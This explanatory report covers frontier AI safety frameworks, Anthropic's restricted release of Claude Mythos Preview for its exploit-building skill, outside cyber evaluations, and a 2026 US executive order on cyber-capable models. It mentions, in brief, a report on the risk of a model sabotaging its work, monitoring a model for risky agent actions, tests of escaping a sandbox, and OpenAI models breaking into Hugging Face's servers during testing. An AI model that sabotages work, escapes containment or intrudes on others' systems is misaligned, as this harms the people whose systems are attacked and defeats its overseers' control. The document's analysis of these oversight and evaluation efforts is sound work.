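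On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the statement to an amended prospectus for the company's share offering. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the judgment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

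Setting the threshold at two did not prevent this disagreement, because when the estimate is 1.97, small choices about the baseline or the measure of progress can decide the answer. A forecast adds more room for judgment. Outsiders also could not check the answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the disagreement.

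When a model meets the threshold, Anthropic is committed to less than it would have been under earlier versions of its policy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

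Once a model has met the AI research threshold, Anthropic must still obtain an outside review of any risk report on it that has significant redactions. Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has clear evidence of a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises the same if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

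*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The timing is weak evidence that the pause was connected with the threshold, because the policy also allows Anthropic to pause for other reasons.

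### Safeguards before a confirmed crossing

Developers have often applied safeguards without first deciding that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, the safeguards its policy required for models that could significantly help novices make weapons. These include filters for dangerous requests, checks on users seeking exemptions, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. Anthropic had been able to rule out that earlier models had crossed the threshold, but it could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the protections without determining whether the model had crossed it.

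According to the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic similarly applied safeguards against novel biological and chemical weapons in June 2026 without confirming that the threshold for those weapons had been crossed.

Anthropic was also cautious about AI research before November. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying only on those assessments, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

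OpenAI has done the same with hacking. In December 2025 it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels of cybersecurity capability", according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent. On September 1 the company decided that Astra had reached the level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected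 systems "without a person guiding each step". The threshold says "without human intervention", which is stricter if taken literally, since a person could intervene now and then without guiding every step. OpenAI was probably only putting the threshold into plainer words, but a regulator enforcing it would have to choose one meaning.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, its highest level, which led to stronger safeguards for release. Reaching Critical does not require OpenAI to withhold a model.

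In all these cases the developer acted when it could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. This guards against the worst mistake, releasing a dangerous model because the tests were inconclusive. But it puts the working threshold below the written one, and nobody outside the company can tell how far below. "We cannot rule it out" also resembles OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2, although the frameworks name the capability they are concerned with. OpenAI's statement about Astra concerned one kind of hacking, and four weeks of further testing could confirm or refute it.

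### How outside assessors have graded the frameworks

METR's review of the twelve frameworks found that nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve described safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. These counts show how common each element is but little about how precisely the frameworks define it. For example, Google DeepMind's "severe scale" and Anthropic's threshold for AI research both count as capability thresholds, however precisely each is defined.

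In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve companies more strictly. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with reasoning and quotations from the frameworks. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

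Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, also pointed to missing quantitative thresholds. Even a precise threshold does little good if the company only promises to consider acting on it, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development.

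The percentages depend heavily on the grading criteria. Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was also lead author on the framework behind the criteria. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, that they graded whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The grades predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the company's 34% does not describe the current text. The finding about undefined words is more reliable than the scores, because anyone can check it by reading the thresholds.

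### Why developers have not drawn sharper lines

Developers reply that nobody yet knows enough to be more exact. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Microsoft says in its framework that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while understanding of AI risk is still developing.

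Anthropic's experience gives some support to this. The first version of its policy had more exact rules, including testing every three months and a safety buffer of six times the effective computing power, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. After a year, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. It concluded that the three-month deadline made staff rush, and extended it to six months. It dropped the buffer because the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large it should be. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms.

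The same episode shows that exact rules make compliance easier to check. Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because the policy had set a deadline. Nobody could judge as clearly whether it had correctly applied the phrase "significantly help".

Companies can already use exact numbers as thresholds. METR notes that the AI developers xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. But a precise score may not measure the danger. If a company promises stronger safeguards once a model scores 50% on a hacking test, everyone can see whether the model has reached the threshold, but the company still has to explain why 50% is the right threshold.

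The grades from Stelling and colleagues partly support the developers' argument. They calculated what a company would score if it matched the best competitor on each criterion. On governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Immature science cannot explain much of that gap, because other AI companies already follow these practices. On risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, it would score only 39%, because there is less good practice to copy from competitors.

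Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and changed the AI research threshold in three of them. It made the last of those changes four months before declaring the threshold met. Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot easily distinguish improvement from weakening when a company does not explain its changes. Anthropic keeps a public log that explains its changes, and the reason it gave in July, that the threshold should capture accelerating progress, is coherent. But the company still wrote the threshold, revised it and decided when its own models had met it. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

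## What did Anthropic say about Claude Mythos Preview, and did the evidence support it?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and said it would not offer the model to the public. In its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic attributed the decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. During testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It also wrote exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, without human help. Defenders could use these skills to repair software, but Anthropic expected wide access to speed up attacks too.

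Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners that would get the model. They were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple and Broadcom, the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. All participants had to agree to use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By June 2, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

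Anthropic said it needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs" before the public could have a model this capable. OpenAI had named no such condition in 2019. Anthropic planned to try the safeguards first on a less capable Claude Opus model, but it did not say how reliable they would have to be.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the company had never formally planned to make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic first tried the model internally and with a very small outside group, and Graham said their feedback led to the restricted launch.

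### What the footnote means

A footnote in the system card states that the decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy set no threshold for hacking, so it could not have required the restriction. The law probably did not require it either. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes release as broadly a matter for the companies' discretion.

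The year's best-known restricted release was therefore based on a separate judgment. Anthropic published its reason and much of its evidence, but it did not publish a level of hacking skill above which it would restrict a model. Outsiders could check whether Mythos Preview was as capable as Anthropic said, but they could not work out whether the company would also restrict its next model.

In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low". This conclusion covers four dangers, none of which is hacking: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, models that act against their developers' intentions, and automated research. Anthropic believed the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

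"Catastrophic" also has two meanings in the document. In Anthropic's own policy, it means harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For legal compliance, the company uses a lower threshold that includes more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. A wave of cyberattacks could cost several billion dollars and still fall far short of the policy's definition. Someone who read only the line about catastrophic risks could have concluded that there was little to regulate. But on the same day, Anthropic warned in the Glasswing post that the fallout from such capabilities for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

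### Who wrote "too dangerous" this time?

Anthropic did not use the phrase "too dangerous to release" in the Glasswing post or in the parts of the system card that explain the release decision and the cyber tests. The closest phrase in the post was "dangerous in the wrong hands", which described AI models in general. Journalists supplied the stronger wording within a day.

- On April 8, Euronews published Davies (2026), *Why Anthropic’s most powerful AI model Mythos Preview is too dangerous*. Under that headline, the article reported only that Anthropic considered the model not ready for a public launch.
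- On April 10, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that "the company says" the model is so skilled at exploiting flaws "that it's too dangerous to release".
- More than a week after the announcement, Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* told readers that "the company says Mythos is too dangerous to release publicly".
- On April 24, *TIME* put the phrase in quotation marks in the headline of Ostrovsky (2026), *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*.
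- Looking back on April, Nature's *Too dangerous to release* reported that Anthropic had "announced it had made an AI model too dangerous to be released".

"Too dangerous to release" fairly summarizes what Anthropic did, but it leaves out the part of Anthropic's claim that concerned timing. In Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers argued that defenders needed a head start before similar models became widely available. They expected powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but worried about the period before then.

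The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* also stated that OpenAI had "declared" GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" seven years earlier, but OpenAI had not written that either.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, gave another version on April 10, when he told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) quotes the interview. Anthropic had mentioned "ongoing discussions" with the government in its post, but no agreement, and its stated condition for wider access was better safeguards, not official approval. If Hassett was describing a real agreement, the government already had an informal say over the release, with no published test for when officials would be satisfied. But he may have been speaking loosely.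 Whether there was an agreement matters because a company can end its own precaution whenever it likes, but would find it harder to break a promise to the White House.

### What the tests found

Anthropic's standard hacking tests had become too easy to measure the model's ability. Mythos Preview solved each of 35 puzzles from Cybench, a public benchmark, in all ten attempts. CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks, tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description. Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model.

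A test using an old version of the Firefox browser showed a much larger gap. Anthropic gave each model flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had since repaired, and asked it to turn them into working exploits. Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test was easier than attacking a real browser because Anthropic had left out some of Firefox's defences. Almost every success also depended on the same two flaws, though Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models when Anthropic removed them.

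Outsiders could not immediately check Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. Software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of them by the announcement, so publishing the rest would have helped attackers. For some findings, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would let it prove later what it had known in April. It also hired security contractors to review the model's reports before sending them to software makers. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reviewed reports. That supports the claim that the flaws were serious, although Anthropic chose and paid the reviewers.

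The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test one skill at a time. To see whether models could sustain a longer operation, the institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

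Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. By then the institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table shows how often each model completed the company network simulation and "Cooling Tower", a second simulation based on industrial control systems.

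| Model | "The Last Ones", completions in ten attempts | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 at first, 3 in the May report | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 3 in ten attempts |

The first figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

The simulated networks were easy targets because the model started with access, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In Scientific American, Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Other outside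 testers, whose results Anthropic included in the system card, found that an early version of the model could not discover any new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, an environment built to contain software.

The scores may also understate what the model could do, because its performance was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on how much text it could process. The number of completions also doubled between two versions with the same name, so a regulator that had recorded three in ten in April would have had an outdated result by May. This is a problem for any threshold that relies on a single test before release.

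### Was the warning warranted?

Some experts thought that Anthropic had dramatised an expected advance. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" in Scientific American, and said that many colleagues regarded the model as "pretty much more of the same". Martin thought it was a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world, and said that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity. Anthropic had reasons to exaggerate, including publicity and a group of large companies that would eventually pay for the model. But its claims could still be true, and neither Swire nor Martin denied that the model was a significant advance.

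AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools, raised a more technical objection. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that AISLE had tested small, cheap models that anyone can download on the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and that the models "recovered much of the same analysis". If so, withholding Mythos Preview would keep little from attackers. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* replied that AISLE had shown the small models the relevant code and given them hints. Recognising a flaw in a selected passage is far easier than finding it in a large program.

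Fort replied in a comment on that essay that the critic had confused these small experiments with AISLE's full system, which had found previously unknown flaws in some of the most carefully checked software in the world. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* gives the example of FreeBSD, an operating system in which Anthropic had showcased a serious flaw. AISLE found three more after Anthropic had finished its own search. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview missed flaws and had capable rivals, but weaker evidence that a small model would be enough for an attacker, because AISLE's system also contains a great deal of security expertise.

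Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, helps settle the dispute by separating two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw and building an exploit for it.

Epoch AI found no clear evidence of a large jump in Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, and in May 262% more. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms. Its practical advantage may be that it saves people time, since it generally raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which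 flaws matter.

The evidence on building exploits is much stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one score and compared it with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The Firefox result is consistent with this.

Building exploits is also the skill that Anthropic said had worried it most. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) named it as a primary motivation for the restricted release. The paper appeared after the criticism, but Anthropic had also stressed exploits in April, so this was not a new justification. AISLE's results therefore do little to undermine the main reason for the warning. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, which was sympathetic to the sceptics, noted that the reports on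 cheaper models did not rule out that Mythos was better at building exploits.

Sceptics also pointed to GPT-5.5, which seemed to match Mythos Preview within weeks, although Graham had predicted that rivals would need six to eighteen months. On the AI Security Institute's network attack test, GPT-5.5 did roughly as well as the first version of Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI explains that Anthropic's partners received a stronger version, and that many of the benchmarks used in the comparison were too easy to reveal a difference between the models. On Epoch AI's combined score, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of trend, with an interval of one to five months.

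The network attack alone could not show whether there was a real gap between the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview completed it six times and GPT-5.5 three times. If the models were equally good, Mythos Preview would still get at least six of the nine completions by chance almost one time in five. The case for a real gap depends on "Cooling Tower", which GPT-5.5 never completed, and on newer, harder exploit benchmarks.

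Some sceptics added that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. But only weeks had passed, and the launch is weak evidence about Mythos Preview if GPT-5.5 is worse at building exploits. A rival model released so soon does weaken the case for restriction, because it shortens defenders' head start. Anthropic could reply that this was why it had hurried to give defenders the model.

The tests support Anthropic's claims that the model was far better than earlier models at exploiting software flaws and that it could carry out long attacks without help, at least against weak defences. They do not establish a similar leap in finding flaws. It is harder to say whether a public release would have caused severe damage, because that depends on who would have used the model and how quickly companies would have fixed their software. Epoch AI expected that, with wide access, companies would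 have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. This forecast rests on considerably better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2.

### OpenAI's restricted releases

OpenAI also restricted access to models that spring. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber to selected users in April, and on April 16 it announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. Ostrovsky reported that GPT-Rosalind significantly outperformed OpenAI's public models on tasks in chemistry, biology and experimental design. Only "qualified customers" could use it, through a "trusted access program".

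These were specialised models for vetted professionals, whereas the model Anthropic had held back was general-purpose and its most capable. Yet the *TIME* headline covered all of them, even though the danger from GPT-Rosalind was biological.

The companies' methods later became more alike. In October Anthropic expanded its own programme for security professionals into three tiers of access, and said existing Glasswing members would move into one of them. By then, access depended more on an applicant's qualifications than on whether Anthropic had picked them as a partner.

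### The first official reactions

US officials knew about the model before the public did. An Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect US networks, but would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon. At the time, Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk.

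On April 7, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's anonymous sources named the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting.

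RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* also reported the meeting, citing two sources. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Hassett then confirmed the meeting on the record and said it was appropriate for Bessent to make the banks aware of the risks.

The meeting took place before the "too dangerous" headlines of April 8 and later, so they cannot have prompted it. Anthropic's private briefings are a more likely cause. But government organisations had also tested the model before the announcement, and Bloomberg did not report whether Bessent and Powell relied on such tests or on Anthropic's description. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the officials were worried about the financial system and that the meeting was unrelated to the administration's quarrel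 with Anthropic.

Bessent and Powell were asking banks to prepare for such models, not deciding when a developer may release one. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal commentary in Notice & Comment, treats the meeting as a private briefing. Other countries' first steps were similar. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on April 10, German banks consulted the authorities and cyber experts the following week, and the Bank of England said it had intensified its testing of AI risks.

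## How did the US government turn the Mythos warning into a threshold?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of models that meet this threshold can then give the government early access to them. The government has not published the threshold.

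### The draft Trump declined to sign

By early May, officials were working on more than one plan. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from the White House, had just held two meetings with industry about models such as Mythos Preview. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use. On May 8, Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a draft order that would not require government approval for new models.

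The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on May 21, then called it off about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks reportedly raised the industry's worry that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters that the order might hinder the country's lead over China.

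Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full. The draft's threshold clause is word for word the one Trump signed in June. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the texts. The signed order cut the government's early access from a maximum of 90 days to 30, after some in the industry had pushed for 14, and it added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the scheme's drafters must consult. The reported bargaining was over the length of early access. The draft gave companies no proposed level of danger to bargain over, because it left the NSA to set one.

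The law firm Jones Walker took the cut as a sign that people saw the review as harmful to competitiveness rather than as a safeguard. There was also a practical reason for a shorter review. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that the government had enough staff to handle the models that could queue up in 90 days, and cited a recent three-month period in which companies had released six models.

### How section 3 works

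Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the scheme.

Officials first had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to test AI models for "advanced cyber capabilities", and to set the level above which a model is covered. The order does not define "advanced", or specify whether officials should test a model with its safeguards on and how many attempts the model gets. Those two testing choices can determine whether a model passes a hacking test.

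The order then provides that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Read literally, the clause has the director set the threshold, and other officials could then compare a model's score with it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* reads the clause as letting the NSA decide whether a particular model qualifies. That reading gives the director room to judge each model separately, which is closer to a standard than a rule.

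The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". A developer that offered only two days would still be within the terms of the order. The developer and the government then choose together which partners get early access, to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

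Press accounts often simplified the order's 30-day period. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described the 30 days as coming before a model's public release, but in the order they come before its release to trusted partners. Just Security points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners can have exclusive access to a model. A developer and the government could agree never to release it to the public.

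Nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one without a statutory basis, and the order cites none. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can therefore decline the invitation to a review and release the model anyway.

The signed order also does not specify what should happen if the review goes badly. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) had reported before the cancelled ceremony that the draft would postpone this question. Jones Walker concluded that the framework lacks "the ability to say no", which usually separates oversight from observation.

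A developer could still have reasons to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advised clients that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, called the scheme voluntary "in name only" because the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days after the signing.

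The order treats covered frontier models as useful for defense as well as dangerous. Section 2 directs CISA's parent department to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them, where appropriate, to defend themselves. Anthropic had used the same reasoning for Project Glasswing.

### Did the warning lead to the order?

The order does not name Mythos or Anthropic or use the word "dangerous", but it resembles the warning in its subject and its method of controlling access.

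What the threshold covers is better evidence of its link to the Mythos warning. President Biden's 2023 order listed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the evasion of human control alongside cyberattacks. Trump's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, Anthropic's main stated reason for restricting Mythos Preview.

The similarity in access is weaker evidence because by late May a drafter could have picked up the idea from several places besides Anthropic. OpenAI already ran a "trusted access program" for vetted customers. In a letter of May 13 published by the Office of Representative Latta (2026), members of Congress asked the National Cyber Director to expand "controlled defensive access" to AI hacking tools for "trusted defenders", though they may have had Mythos in mind, since they were writing about AI that finds and exploits software flaws at great scale.

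Reporting from the time connects the order with Mythos. Axios wrote in early May that the White House had been "scrambling to understand" the model's hacking abilities since the announcement. Politico's story on the leaked draft, *Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (Cai, 2026), described the draft as a response to fears that products from companies such as Anthropic could unleash devastating cyberattacks. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the Treasury's unusual role in a cybersecurity order may reflect Secretary Scott Bessent's "outsized" influence on AI policy after Mythos. On the day Anthropic announced the model, Bessent had called in the heads of large banks to discuss it.

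Later commentators were more definite. The Center for American Progress said that Anthropic's development of Mythos had triggered the order, while the Brennan Center called the model's release "part of the motivation". An article on the legal site Mondaq named OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a catalyst too. These are outsiders' judgments, and the strongest evidence, an official citing the warning as a reason, is missing. In the order, Trump said only that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations".

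The order may instead have come from the government's own testing of AI models. One of Axios' sources said the Pentagon testing plan was being developed before Mythos. On May 5, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements for testing models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this kind of testing, and Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the May draft as largely an extension of that work.

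This explanation probably accounts for part of the order, but not for its focus on hacking. The Pentagon plan concerned AI that governments use, whereas the order covers models that may not yet have any users outside the developer. The May agreements came a month after the Mythos announcement, so they can't show that officials were already moving in this direction independently of it. If Commerce's test results had driven the order, one would expect Commerce to lead the new process, but the order gave the NSA the decision on the threshold. In June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The NSA may have run its own tests of Mythos Preview, but the results would be secret, so outsiders can't check whether they drove the order.

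Mythos most likely gave a subject and some urgency to plans already under way. It is harder to tell whether officials were reacting to Anthropic's warning or to the model itself. Days before the cancelled ceremony, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged the president to sign the order and called for more oversight of "potentially dangerous" models. But the drafters chose the phrase "advanced cyber capabilities", which describes what a model can do, and left the NSA to decide what level of capability would meet the threshold.

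### The August framework

On August 3, a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete. Staff went through it with companies the next day, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The White House did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies in the process would get the details.

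Outsiders know about the framework's contents mainly through people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The table compares this account with the two earlier texts.

| | May draft | Signed order | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
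| Covered models | Those above a threshold on classified cyber tests | Same | Closed-source, state-of-the-art and a national security risk |
| Government's early access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Open models | No mention | No mention | Excluded |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The reported definition differs from the order's in several ways. National security risks could include help with biological weapons, which the order's cyber tests would not measure. "State-of-the-art" is also relative, so a model could stop being covered because a better one had appeared, even though its own hacking ability had not changed. The leaked accounts could mean that the framework loosely describes a threshold the NSA has set exactly, or that officials have replaced the order's test with a broader one.

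The people briefed told Axios that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, heard the same from a person familiar with the briefing. A company might therefore read the terms differently from the officials reviewing its model. For example, a company whose new model leads the public coding benchmarks but comes third on hacking could conclude that the model is not state-of-the-art in the sense that matters, release it without a review, and then find that officials disagreed. The release would break no rule, but the company might lose the government's goodwill.

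The exclusion of open (or open-weight) models, whose weights anyone can download, is easier to apply. The framework reportedly also states that it should not be read as restricting such models after release. But making a model's weights public doesn't change how well it hacks. A review before release arguably matters more for open models, because a developer cannot take the weights back once people have copied them.

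One defence of excluding open models is that the strongest ones are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two families of Chinese models. A voluntary scheme depends on developers who want good relations with Washington. This defence doesn't explain why American open models are also exempt. Officials told companies they were considering adding open models, as Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Some open-model developers might not object to being included, since Nolan found worries that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

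During the review, the developer would reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. This makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but the review might come too late to prevent harm that occurs earlier. In July, for example, OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's servers during internal testing.

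### What the government has withheld

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, but Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed very little. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request.

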